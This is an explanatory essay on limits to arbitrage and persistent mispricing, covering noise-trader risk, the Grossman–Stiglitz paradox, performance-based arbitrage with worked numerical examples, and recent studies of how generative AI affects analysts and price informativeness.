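# Limits to arbitrage and the persistence of market mispricing and bubbles

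## What it means for a market to correct a price

Limits to arbitrage are the costs, risks and funding constraints that stop professional traders from removing errors in market prices. Economists study them because much of finance assumes that when a share, bond or currency trades at a wrong price, someone can profit by trading against the error, and that this trading pushes the price back. Economists have argued since at least the 1950s about how reliably this correction happens.

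Calling a price wrong requires something to compare it with. The fundamental value of an asset is what its future cash payments are worth today, given the available information and a fair return for risk. For a share that pays dividends,

V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

where each D is the dividend that a well-informed investor would expect in that year, and r is the yearly return that fairly pays the investor for waiting and for bearing the share's risk. If dividends grow at a steady rate g, the sum shrinks to D₁/(r − g). Take a share with an expected dividend of $4 next year, a fair return of 7 per cent and growth of 3 per cent. It is worth 4/0.04, or $100. A mispricing is a gap between price and fundamental value, so the same share at $120 has a mispricing of $20. A bubble is a large, lasting rise of price above fundamental value, though some economists doubt that anyone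 can identify one in advance.

Economists usually attribute mispricings to noise traders, people who trade on beliefs or needs unrelated to fundamental value. The term owes much to Fischer Black, an economist then at Goldman Sachs. *Noise* (Black, 1986) describes noise traders as people who mistake noise for information or simply like to trade. Black also thought markets needed them. A trader with real information about a company, facing only other informed traders, has to wonder what the other side knows and will often decline to trade. Noise traders give informed traders someone to trade with, but they also put their errors into the price.

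### The corrective trade

Arbitrage means buying the cheaper of two identical or similar assets and selling the more expensive one, to profit when their prices converge. Suppose a company has two classes of share that pay identical dividends, and class A trades at $50 while class B trades at $55. An arbitrageur, a professional who trades against mispricing (usually with other people's money), buys 100 A shares for $5,000. She also sells 100 B shares short, which means she borrows them from a holder, sells them for $5,500, and must return 100 B shares later. Suppose her broker keeps the $5,500 as security and also requires margin, money she puts up herself, equal to half the value of each side. She then puts up $2,500 for the A shares, borrowing the rest of the purchase price from the broker, and $2,750 for the B shares, a total of $5,250.

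If the two prices meet at $52, she gains $200 on the A shares and $300 on the B shares. The total is $500 wherever they meet, even at $20, and the dividends she collects on A cover the ones she owes on B. She earns about 9.5 per cent on her money, before interest and the fee for borrowing shares. Her orders also help correct the prices, since buying A tends to raise its price and selling B tends to lower it. Others can make the same trade until the gap is too small to justify the effort.

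But suppose B first climbs to $65 while A stays at $50. She has lost $1,000 on paper, which leaves $4,250 of her margin, and the broker now requires $5,750 because the borrowed shares have become more valuable. She must find $1,500 or close the position at a loss. Anyone who enters the trade now stands to make three times what she stood to make when she entered. Economists use the term noise-trader risk for the danger that a mispricing grows before it shrinks.

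Textbooks have often left out the capital and risk that arbitrage involves. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, start from a standard definition under which arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk, then test it on a very simple trade. Two futures contracts on the same German government bonds are priced at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt does not have to borrow securities, but she must deposit DM6,500 in good-faith money across the two exchanges, and she owes another DM5,000 at once if the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000. The real contracts also differed in trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms, so the two positions did not offset each other exactly. Shleifer and Vishny argue that most real arbitrage in bonds and shares is risky in this way. Arbitrage is harder still when a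 share has no equivalent security to trade against, because the arbitrageur has only her own estimate of its value to trade on, and bad news about the company can ruin her even if that estimate was sensible when she made it.

### The efficient-market hypothesis and Friedman's argument

The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that trading of this sort, together with ordinary competition for information, keeps prices in line with what people know. In the usual definition, given by Eugene Fama in 1970, an efficient market is one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information. As Cochrane (2013) explains, when traders get a signal that future values will be high, they compete to buy and bid the price up until it reflects the signal. The signal then no longer helps predict the price.

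The efficient market hypothesis doesn't require every trader to be rational, only that the rational ones have enough capital and willingness to take risk to offset the rest. According to Shleifer and Vishny, the classic version, in Fama's 1965 work, implicitly assumes a very large number of tiny arbitrageurs, each taking so small a position that neither risk nor a shortage of capital limits their trading.

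Milton Friedman had already given a reason to expect sensible traders to win. In a 1953 essay, he argued for floating exchange rates and answered the economist Ragnar Nurkse, who had concluded, mainly from the French franc's experience between 1922 and 1926, that floating rates invite destabilizing speculation. Friedman replied, as Tavlas (2024) recounts in *The Antagonists*, that speculators can in general destabilize a currency's price only if, on average, they sell when it is low and buy when it is high, which loses them money. For example, if a currency is worth $1.00 and traders push its price around by buying at $1.10 and selling at $0.90, they lose 20 cents on every round trip to whoever takes the other side. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) sets out the general form of the argument, which it finds in both Friedman and Fama. In this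 argument, arbitrageurs trade against mistaken traders and drive prices close to value, while the mistaken traders lose money to them and eventually leave the market.

The argument is good, but it is easy to read too much into it. Tavlas points out that Friedman offered no empirical evidence in the essay, his own or anyone else's. Friedman also allowed that a floating rate might repeatedly overshoot and undershoot its final position. The argument does not establish how long the losses take, either. De Long and colleagues cite 1979 work by Stephen Figlewski, which found that noise traders might need a very long time to lose most of their money because arbitrageurs who face risk take only limited positions against them. New noise traders can also enter the market while the old ones go broke.

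Economists dispute whether profitable speculation must steady a price. In the model in Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, the effect depends on how long shocks to money supply growth last. When the shocks persist, speculators buy strong currencies and sell weak ones, and the exchange rate swings more than it would without speculation. When the shocks are temporary, speculators buy the weak currency because they expect it to recover, and Friedman's conclusion that speculation steadies the price holds. The logic of buying low and selling high is therefore not enough to show whether speculation will steady a price.

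### Black's factor of two

Black proposed calling a market efficient if price is more than half of value and less than twice value. By that standard, he thought, "almost all markets are efficient almost all of the time", with "almost all" meaning at least 90 per cent.

This standard is loose, since a share worth $100 meets it at $51 and at $199. Black admitted that the factor of two was arbitrary and based it on intuition about how uncertain estimates of value are and how strongly prices are pulled back toward value. He thought that errors accumulate, so the price tends to drift farther from value over time. But as the gap widens, informed traders take larger positions and more of them enter the market, and some may go as far as a merger or a leveraged buyout (the purchase of a whole company with borrowed money). The pull toward value therefore strengthens as the gap grows, though it can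 still be too gradual to notice. Black placed himself between the economists Robert Merton and Robert Shiller, seeing larger departures from efficiency than Merton did and much smaller ones than Shiller did.

The dividend formula shows why a factor of two is less extreme than it sounds. The share above was worth $100 with a fair return of 7 per cent and growth of 3 per cent. With a fair return of 6 per cent and growth of 4 per cent, it is worth 4/0.02, or $200. Few analysts could say with confidence which pair is right for a company's whole future.

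Some later evidence offers modest support for Black's view. *Black was right* (2017) reports that markets tend to trend over months and reverse over several years, which is consistent with prices that stray from value by roughly a factor of two and take years to return. It attributes the pattern to a mix of trend-followers and traders who act only when a price is clearly wrong, and it describes the correcting force as weak. However, only price movements can be observed here. Value has to be inferred, and slow reversals could also come from changes in the return that investors demand for bearing risk.

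### Hard to beat, or right

People use the word "efficient" for two claims about a market. One is that prices are hard to beat, meaning that an investor cannot reliably earn more than a fair return for risk by trading on available information. The other is that prices are right, or close to fundamental value. If prices are right, they are hard to beat because there are no errors to exploit, but prices that are hard to beat may still be wrong.

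A price can stay badly wrong while hardly anyone demonstrably profits from the error. In a hypothetical case, a share worth $100 trades at $150, and its price will drift down to $100 over ten years. The share is overpriced by 50 per cent, but a short seller who knows all this earns only about 4 per cent a year from the drift. Individual shares are volatile, and if this one's yearly return has a standard deviation of 30 per cent, she would need about 225 years of results before an average gain of 4 per cent was two standard errors above zero. Her clients would not wait that long, and over any period that matters to a career, they could not tell a skilled trader from a lucky one.

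Black made much the same point without the arithmetic. Noise makes profitable trading possible but also difficult, partly because informed traders can never be sure that their information is not already in the price. His example was shares that are cheap relative to earnings, which can lag comparable shares for years even if they have higher expected returns.

A short seller could improve her odds by betting against hundreds of overpriced shares whose pricing errors are unrelated, because gains and losses from chance would tend to average out. De Long and colleagues say that arbitrageurs would eliminate small, unrelated errors, and they build their model on errors that affect the whole market. On that reasoning, the mispricings most likely to last are those that affect many shares at once, because arbitrageurs can't easily diversify away the risk of betting against them.

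A common piece of evidence for efficiency therefore supports only the weaker claim. De Long and colleagues cite Michael Jensen's 1968 finding that stock-picking mutual funds charged high fees and failed to beat the market. This finding gives most people a reason not to pay a stock-picker, but it provides very little evidence about whether the market as a whole was priced at half its value or double it.

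Some people expect markets to act as a check on AI-run firms, where AI systems make the main operating decisions and perhaps no human understands how the firm works. Investors can discipline such a firm only if its share price responds to what the firm is doing and what it is worth, so a price that is merely hard to trade against profitably would not provide that check.

### Why the kind of evidence matters

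Any test of whether prices are right also tests the model used to determine the right price. Fama named this the joint-hypothesis problem. In an interview in Walker's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama said that nobody can claim prices reflect all available information without taking a stance on what the price should be, which requires a model of risk and of how risk relates to expected return.

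Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates this with the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on its beta, a measure of how strongly the share moves with the market. Suppose the model predicts that a group of shares will return 7 per cent a year, but they return 10 per cent over several decades. Investors may have underpriced the shares, or the shares may carry a risk that beta misses, and the extra 3 percentage points are compensation for bearing it. The data reject the combination of market efficiency and the model, but do not by themselves show which of the two is wrong.

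Comparing two claims to the same cash flows largely avoids the problem. Whatever the right dividends and discount rate are, they are the same for both claims, so the two values must be equal. This is the law of one price. In the trade with A and B shares, nobody had to know whether the company was worth $50 or $20 a share to know that one of the prices was wrong. The researcher still has to check that the claims are identical, and the German bond futures were not quite identical. The comparison also does not identify which price is wrong, and it would not detect any mispricing if both shares traded at double their value.

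Experiments avoid the problem in another way, because the experimenter decides what the asset will pay and therefore knows its value. But laboratory markets differ from stock exchanges, so the results may not carry over.

A whole stock market has no near-identical asset to compare it with, and no experimenter has set its value. To call it overpriced, an economist has to forecast its dividends far into the future and choose a fair return. Lowering that return from 7 to 6 per cent and raising long-run dividend growth from 3 to 4 per cent doubles the estimated value, so a market that seemed to be priced at twice its value would be fairly priced. A later crash does not prove that the market was overpriced, since bad news can lower value as well as price. In a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib, Fama said that most bubbles are "twenty-twenty hindsight": people are always saying that prices are too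 high, and the public honours the ones who turn out right and forgets the others. He has a point about how reputations form, but it does not rule out bubbles. Anyone who claims to have found one has to show that information available before the fall already pointed to a much lower value.

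## Theory: why prices cannot reflect everything when research costs money

The efficient-market hypothesis relies on traders who research what assets are worth and compete to trade on what they learn. Research costs money, and traders can recover the cost only by buying below value or selling above it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) presents this as a paradox. If prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did any research, prices would reflect none, and the first trader to pay for some would make a profit. The market must therefore settle between these extremes, in what Grossman and Stiglitz called an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices reflect research only in part and traders recover its cost by trading on the remaining errors.

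### The model

Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Each unit of the risky asset pays

u = θ + ε

where θ (theta) is the part of the payoff that research can uncover and ε (epsilon) is the part that nobody can know in advance. For a drug company, θ might be sales of its existing drugs, which a diligent analyst can estimate from pharmacy records, and ε might be the outcome of a lawsuit. The two parts are independent and normally distributed. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c. A fraction λ (lambda) of traders pay it, and the others look only at the price. All of them have the same aversion to risk, a.

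An informed trader buys (θ − RP)/(aσ²) units, where P is the price, R is what a dollar in the safe asset grows to, and σ² is the variance of ε. She buys more when θ is high relative to the price, and less when she is more risk-averse or when the unknowable part varies more. Good news about θ therefore raises demand, which raises the price.

The uninformed traders understand this. They have watched prices and payoffs for long enough to know how the two go together, so they treat a high price as a sign of a high θ. But the sign is unreliable, because the supply of the asset, x, also varies at random and they cannot see it. A low price might mean that informed traders have bad news, or only that a pension fund needed cash and sold. In the model, watching the price is equivalent to watching

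w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average supply. The second term is an error that hides θ. It shrinks as λ rises, because the price responds more strongly to θ when more traders act on it.

Each trader then decides whether to pay c. When few traders pay, research is lucrative, since the informed tend to buy when the asset is too cheap and sell when it is too dear. As more of them pay, the price gives away more of what they know, and each has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders keep switching until both groups do equally well after the cost of research. That happens when

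e^(ac) = (uncertainty about u given only the price) / (uncertainty about u given θ)

with uncertainty measured as a standard deviation. The higher the cost of research, the more uncertainty it has to remove to be worth buying.

### How much the price reveals

Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and θ, so that it equals 1 when the price reveals θ completely and 0 when it reveals nothing. Let n be the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, or the ratio of what is knowable to what is not. Someone who sees only the price faces all of the variance in ε plus the share 1 − ρ² of the variance in θ. Relative to the variance of ε alone, that is 1 + n(1 − ρ²). Squaring the condition above gives e^(2ac) = 1 + n(1 − ρ²), and so

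1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

If half the variance in the payoff is knowable, n = 1. When ac = 0.05, the right-hand side is e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105, and ρ² is about 0.90. When ac = 0.2, the right-hand side is e^0.4 − 1, or about 0.49, and ρ² falls to about 0.51. For a trader with $100,000 and a risk aversion of 0.00003 per dollar, a conventional assumption at that level of wealth, these two values of ac correspond to research costs of about $1,700 and $6,700. Once ac passes roughly 0.35, nobody buys research and the price carries no information about θ.

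Even the more informative of these prices explains only about 45 per cent of the variance in the payoff, because half of that variance is unpredictable.

### Why noise does not matter, until there is none

The formula for ρ² does not include the randomness of supply, even though this randomness hides the informed traders' knowledge. Suppose a tenth of traders pay for research and the standard deviation of supply then doubles. At first the price reveals less, which makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it. The error in w depends on supply noise divided by λ, so once a fifth of traders are informed, the error returns to its old size and ρ² to its old value. Black's observation that noise traders make informed trading possible holds exactly here.

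Without noise, the model has no equilibrium if research is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it (with n = 1, when ac is below about 0.35). If any traders pay for research, the price fully reveals θ, and each of them would do better to stop paying and infer θ from the price. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, so each trader wants to buy the research. In practice, the market would probably close before noise reached zero. As noise shrinks towards zero, so do the fraction of informed traders and the volume of trade, and running a market costs money even when people hardly trade.

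Grossman and Stiglitz thought that efficient-market theorists had recognized that free information was sufficient for prices to reflect everything, but had missed that it was also necessary. They presented their result as a redefinition of market efficiency and did not think it destroyed the idea.

The inefficiency in this model is also mild. Its uninformed traders know that the price is an imperfect guide and correctly allow for that. Pricing errors come from random changes in supply, and their size depends on the cost of research. Nobody buys because a price has been rising. Informed traders never have to wait out a growing loss, since the asset pays off at the end of a single period. The model therefore explains how a market can be hard to beat even when its prices are wrong, since informed traders earn more than uninformed traders before paying for research but no more afterward. It does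 not explain why a price would climb to twice the asset's value and stay there even though well-informed traders know it is too high.

### Paying someone else to do the research

Most investors do not study companies themselves. *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management* (Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2018) adds fund managers to the Grossman–Stiglitz model. A manager who pays for research can use it on behalf of many clients. But other managers collect fees without doing research, so an investor has to spend money to find and vet an informed one. Investors who don't want to search can invest without information, for instance through an index fund. Others, called "noise allocators", give their money to managers at random.

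Gârleanu and Pedersen measure the inefficiency of prices by η (eta), the natural logarithm of the ratio of uncertainties in the condition above. In the original Grossman–Stiglitz model, η equals ac. Gârleanu and Pedersen treat about 6 per cent as a reasonable value, which means that someone who sees only the price faces about 6 per cent more uncertainty than someone who has done the research, not that prices are wrong by 6 per cent.

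An investor's gain from informed investing equals η divided by her risk aversion. For the investor with $100,000, whose risk aversion comes from Gârleanu and Pedersen's numerical example, that is $2,000. She and the manager bargain and split the gain equally, so the fee is $1,000. She searches only if the remaining $1,000 covers her search cost.

Good managers therefore beat the market after fees by just enough to cover the cost of finding them, while managers who do no research lag behind. The average manager may well do no better than the market, which fits Jensen's finding about mutual funds without implying that all managers lack skill. The model also predicts that large investors' managers will do better, because these investors can spread the cost of a search over more capital. Gârleanu and Pedersen cite 2016 work by Dyck and Pomorski that found this among institutions.

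Prices are "efficiently inefficient" when they are wrong by enough to pay for both research and investors' search for informed managers. When searching gets cheaper, more money reaches these managers, fees fall and prices improve. As search costs approach zero, prices approach full efficiency even if research stays expensive, because a few large managers spread its cost over many clients. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders cannot do this, since each has to buy the information separately. This optimistic result depends on managers always investing in their clients' interest, and Gârleanu and Pedersen deliberately leave out conflicts between the two.

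### Has cheaper data made prices more informative?

In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, cheaper research makes prices more informative, and computers have made a great deal of research cheaper since 1960. Economists cannot observe θ, so to test this prediction, Bai, Philippon and Savov use companies' later earnings as a substitute in *Have financial markets become more informative?* (2016). For each year, they check whether companies with higher share valuations went on to earn more, after allowing for current earnings and industry. They measure informativeness by how much of the variation in later earnings the valuations predict.

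Among the large American firms in the S&P 500, price informativeness at a three-year horizon was 60 per cent higher in 2010 than in 1960, and 80 per cent higher at five years. It rose only modestly at one year, where current earnings are already a good guide.

Prices could have become better at predicting earnings because investors did more research or because companies disclosed more. More disclosure would improve the predictions without giving company managers any new information. Bai and colleagues found larger improvements among shares with more institutional owners, shares with traded options, and growth companies, whose prospects outsiders may judge nearly as well as insiders. These results suggest that investors' research was a cause, though Bai and colleagues concede that none of their tests is perfect.

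The finding also depends on method. In an earlier version, which used both stock and bond prices, Bai and colleagues reported no increase since 1960. Outside the S&P 500, informativeness seems to have fallen. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a changing mix of listed companies, but Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2017) argued in *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?* that a similar change accounted for most of the rise within the S&P 500, because companies in the index had become older and larger.

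Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, then tried to separate what investors know from the kind of company they are pricing. They split informativeness into three factors that multiply together: volatility, growth and data. The growth factor matters because the same piece of news moves the price of a fast-growing company more. The data factor is the share of the uncertainty about a company's own cash flows that investors' information removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Farboodi and colleagues estimated it for four groups of American companies:

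| Companies | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, high-growth | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Large, low-growth | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Small, high-growth | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Small, low-growth | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

These estimates are rough. Those for small, high-growth companies fluctuate widely, and Farboodi and colleagues imposed the 0.95 ceiling after getting a result above 1, which their model does not allow. Still, only large, high-growth companies show a sustained rise. The proposed explanation is that information about a big company is worth more because traders can take bigger positions in its shares, and the biggest companies have grown much bigger. Investors seem to have used their cheaper computing power where it was most profitable, much as Grossman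 and Stiglitz would expect, and most companies gained little from it.

Neither measure could detect a bubble in the whole market, because both only compare companies with one another.

### Research with AI assistance

Interpreting news costs money even when the news itself is free. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) applies the Grossman–Stiglitz argument to this cost. If language models lower it, prices should become more informative.

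Some of the best early evidence comes from times when people lost access to generative AI. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) finds that during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, analysts' forecasts became less accurate and bid–ask spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices) widened. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied ChatGPT outages. According to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches, trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell about 6 per cent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Cheng and colleagues used the drop in each company's trading to estimate how heavily its investors relied on ChatGPT, and found early signs that heavier use made prices more informative in the long run.

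Hedge funds seem to have profited from generative AI. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds adopting it earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what a risk model predicts) 3 to 5 per cent a year higher than those that did not. Other types of fund saw no significant gain. Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning implies that the hedge funds' advantage should shrink as their rivals catch up.

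However, cheaper information does not always improve forecasts. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) compared 46,853 analyst reports from before and after December 2023, when the data company FactSet added an AI tool to its platform. After the change, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26 per cent more sources and appeared sooner after earnings announcements, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to those in other reports. Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered complicated portfolios, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same information showed no such decline, so the likely problem is that busy analysts could not absorb it all. The data show which reports cited FactSet, but not who used the tool. They also end in October 2024, so newer systems that do more of the sifting might produce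 a different result.

More basically, AI may change which information people trade on. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) models investors who combine public records with private observations, such as a visit to a supplier. As software extracts more from the public record, the visit adds less to an investor's forecast, so she trades on it less and the price reflects less of it. In one numerical example, the precision with which prices convey private news falls by about 16 per cent once advanced AI has spread and investors have retrained their models. But prices become more useful to people who cannot afford the analysis, because prices reflect its conclusions. In a simulated market of neural networks, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model fell by 44 per cent as more traders upgraded, much as Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning would suggest.

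There is less evidence from real markets. Across 58,807 quarterly observations of American companies, Shimao found that adding current market data, including the share price, cut the squared error of a simple earnings forecast by 0.60 per cent and that of a more sophisticated one by 0.14 per cent. This is consistent with prices conveying public analysis to people who have not done it themselves, but Shimao did not test whether AI has reduced the private information in actual share prices.

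## Theory: why informed traders hold back when prices are wrong

The asset in Grossman and Stiglitz's model pays off after a single period, but most real assets have no fixed payoff date. A trader who buys an underpriced share makes most of her profit by selling it later, at a price that depends on what other people then believe. In the meantime, her clients may withdraw their money and her lenders may ask for more collateral. Economists have built a well-known model around each of these risks, and in all of them some traders know the right price but don't trade enough to correct the market price.

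### The risk in other people's opinions

De Long and colleagues model a market in which the right price is obvious. Two assets pay the same certain dividend, r, in every period forever. Anyone can turn a unit of the first asset into a unit of goods, or the reverse, so its price is always 1. The second asset's supply is fixed at one unit, so its price depends on demand, although its fundamental value is also 1.

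People buy assets when they are young, and when they are old they sell them to the next generation and spend the money. A fraction μ (mu) of each generation are noise traders, who overestimate the second asset's next price by an amount ρ (rho), or underestimate it if ρ is negative. Their error changes unpredictably from one generation to the next, around an average of ρ* and with variance σ². The remaining people are arbitrageurs. They know exactly how wrong today's noise traders are, but they cannot know how wrong the next generation will be. Everyone is averse to risk, to a degree set by γ (gamma). The price of the second asset is then

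p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

The first term, 1, is the asset's fundamental value. The second is the effect of today's mood, which is positive when the current noise traders are more optimistic than usual, negative when they are less optimistic, and zero on average. The third reflects their usual mood, and optimism that recurs in every generation raises the price permanently. The last term is a discount for risk. Whoever buys the asset today must sell it to people whose mood nobody can predict, and both informed and noise traders want compensation for that. The asset's dividends are riskless, so all of this risk comes from the noise traders.

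The discount for risk can be large. Suppose a period is long enough for money in the safe asset to double (r = 1), half of all traders are noise traders, ρ* and σ are both 0.4, and γ is 25, which makes everyone very cautious. The noise traders' usual optimism adds 0.20 to the price, and the discount for risk takes off 0.50. The average price is therefore 0.70, which is 30 per cent below the identical twin's price of 1, even though half the market is too optimistic about the asset. The price usually moves between about 0.60 and 0.80.

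### Why noise traders can earn more

Noise traders in this model buy high and sell low, as Friedman said destabilizing speculators must. But on average they earn more than arbitrageurs by

ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²)/(2γμσ²)

and this can be positive. The first ρ* is there because optimists hold more of the risky asset, which pays well for its price. Two things reduce their advantage. Their own buying makes the asset dearer (the ρ*² term), and they buy the most when other noise traders are also buying, just before the price is likely to fall (the σ² in the numerator). De Long and colleagues call this bad timing the "Friedman effect". The denominator works in the noise traders' favour, because the more risk they create, the less willing arbitrageurs are to bet against them.

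With the numbers above, the average noise trader holds 1.4 units of the risky asset and the average arbitrageur 0.6. Each unit earns 0.30 more than the same money would earn in the safe asset, so the noise trader's extra 0.8 units bring in 0.24. Bad timing costs her 0.16, which leaves her ahead by 0.08 per period. She stays ahead as long as ρ* is between 0.2 and 0.8. If she is less optimistic than that, she holds too little of the asset to make up for her bad timing, and if she is more optimistic, she and the other noise traders pay too much for it.

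This answers Friedman's argument as he stated it, but only if traders are very risk-averse. If γ were 12.5, the average price would be 0.95, and no degree of optimism would let noise traders earn more. Even in the example with the higher γ, noise traders are not better off, because they take more risk than they would choose if they understood it, and the extra return does not make up for it. Everyone's higher returns come at the expense of those who owned the asset when noise traders first appeared and its average price fell from 1 to 0.70.

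### Higher average returns and survival

A high average return can come from a few enormous successes among many failures. Suppose that a trader's wealth either rises by 70 per cent or halves each year, with equal chances. Average wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, so after 20 years the average across many such traders is almost seven times what they started with. But a trader who has had ten good years and ten bad ones has only a fifth of her money left. De Long and colleagues concede that noise traders might likewise be poor "virtually for certain" even if their expected wealth is high. They had not found a workable way to test whether noise traders survive in a model where those traders also move prices.

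They looked instead at whom new investors copy, as when a pension fund chooses a money manager. If newcomers copy whichever group had the higher recent returns, the outcome depends on the noise traders' starting share of the market. With the numbers above, noise traders tend to take over if they start with more than 40 per cent and to fade away if they start with less. When they are few, they create so little risk that arbitrageurs bet heavily against them and win. If dividends are also uncertain, arbitrageurs are more careful and noise traders never fade away entirely.

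However, noise traders do die out if newcomers take account of the risk behind past returns. De Long and colleagues think many investors would mistake the rewards of taking risk for skill. This seems plausible, but it is an assumption about people that the model cannot confirm.

### How much depends on short horizons

The arbitrageurs in this model must sell after one period. A trader who lived forever could buy the risky asset at 0.70, sell the safe one short at 1, and keep the difference of 0.30. The dividends she received would always cover the ones she owed, and she would never have to close the position. Even a few extra periods would help, because she would collect more dividends and have more chances to sell at a good price.

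A real arbitrageur's horizon can be short even if she expects a long career. De Long and colleagues give the example of pension funds that review their managers every three years. Her willingness to bet against a mispricing depends on how long she can wait compared with how long opinions take to change. When errors persist, prices can stray farther from value, yet arbitrageurs bet less against the mispricing because they don't expect prices to return fully to value within their horizon. Some may do better by predicting what noise traders will buy next, which can mean riding a bubble.

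In *The Limits of Investor Behavior*, Loewenstein and Willard (2006) object to two unusual features of the market in noise-trader models. Investors can move any amount into or out of the safe asset at a fixed return, and an asset's owner can face unlimited losses. The price gap between identical assets disappears if withdrawals and losses are limited, or if the interest rate responds to supply and demand. According to the Smith School of Business (2007), they also found that some markets in De Long and colleagues' model do not clear, meaning that supply does not equal demand.

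Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, a survey of the theory, accept that the result about identical assets may not be robust but still consider this kind of risk an important obstacle to arbitrage. That seems right. The objection is a serious problem for using the model to show that two perfectly safe, identical assets could sell at different prices forever, but much less of a problem for the idea that a trader who may have to sell next year will worry about what other investors will think then.

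### Clients who judge by results

Shleifer and Vishny argue that arbitrageurs have short horizons because they usually trade with other people's money, and those clients judge them by past returns. Clients do this because they usually do not understand the trades, and because managers keep their methods secret so that rivals cannot copy them.

When a manager loses money, she may have been unlucky, she may lack skill, or the mispricing she bet against may have grown. In the last case her trade has become more attractive, but her clients cannot tell which explanation is right. They may therefore reasonably withdraw money just when the expected return is highest. Shleifer and Vishny call arbitrage under these conditions "performance-based arbitrage".

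Their model has three dates. At date 3 everyone learns that the asset is worth V, so anyone who buys below V and can wait is certain to profit. Noise traders are too pessimistic, by S₁ at date 1 and possibly by a larger amount, S₂, at date 2. Arbitrageurs start with funds of F₁ and invest D₁ of them. The prices are

p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

and if the pessimism deepens, the funds left at date 2 are

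F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁).

The expression in brackets is the fraction of the investment that the arbitrageurs have lost. The letter a, which stood for risk aversion in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, here measures how strongly funding responds to losses. If a is 0, clients replace every dollar lost. If a is 1, the fund shrinks by the amount of the loss. If a is above 1, the fund shrinks by more than the loss because clients also withdraw money.

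Shleifer and Vishny use V = 1, F₁ = 0.2, a = 1.2, S₁ = 0.3 and S₂ = 0.4. If arbitrageurs invest everything at date 1, the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.90. At date 2, the price depends on how much money the arbitrageurs have left, which in turn depends on the price. Putting the funding rule into the price equation gives p₂ = 0.56 + 0.267p₂, so p₂ = 0.7636. The arbitrageurs have lost about 15 per cent of their investment, or 0.0303, and clients have withdrawn another 0.0061, which leaves funds of 0.1636. If funding had stayed at 0.2, the price would have been 0.80.

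The same equations give the outcome for other values of a:

| Response of funding to losses (a) | Price at date 2 | Funds at date 2 | Units held, from 0.222 at date 1 | Return from waiting until date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.171 | 0.222 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | 0.214 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

When a is 1.2, clients withdraw 20 cents for each dollar lost, and arbitrageurs sell some of their holding even though the return from waiting has risen from 11 per cent at date 1 to 31 per cent. This is a fire sale, a forced sale below fundamental value when the natural buyers lack money. Each extra cent of pessimism at date 2 now lowers the price by about 1.36 cents, compared with one cent if funding were steady. Most of the extra fall in this example comes from losses that nobody replaces, which alone would lower the price from 0.80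 to 0.771. The withdrawals lower it by less than another cent. When a is 3, clients withdraw two more dollars for each dollar lost, and the price falls to where it would be without arbitrageurs.

The arbitrageurs anticipate the danger of withdrawals, so they invest everything at date 1 only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35 per cent. At a chance of 50 per cent, they invest 0.1743 and keep the rest in cash. The price at date 1 is then 0.8743, lower than if they had invested everything. But if pessimism does deepen, they can use the cash to buy more of the asset, and the price is 0.7766, higher than it would otherwise be.

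### Shleifer and Vishny's caveats

Shleifer and Vishny conclude that markets become less efficient when funding follows performance, but only in extreme circumstances, when prices are far from value and arbitrageurs have already invested nearly everything they have. In their example, the mispricing either vanishes at date 2 or gets worse. If prices instead recovered gradually, early gains would bring arbitrageurs new money, which could speed up the rest of the recovery, so the conclusion may not hold in general.

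Even then, clients may be slow to withdraw their money, or their contracts may stop them. Some hedge funds bar withdrawals for one to three years. A manager with several unrelated trades will seldom lose on all of them at once. Arbitrageurs with their own money could also step in, and if enough of them did, the price would recover and nobody would have to sell.

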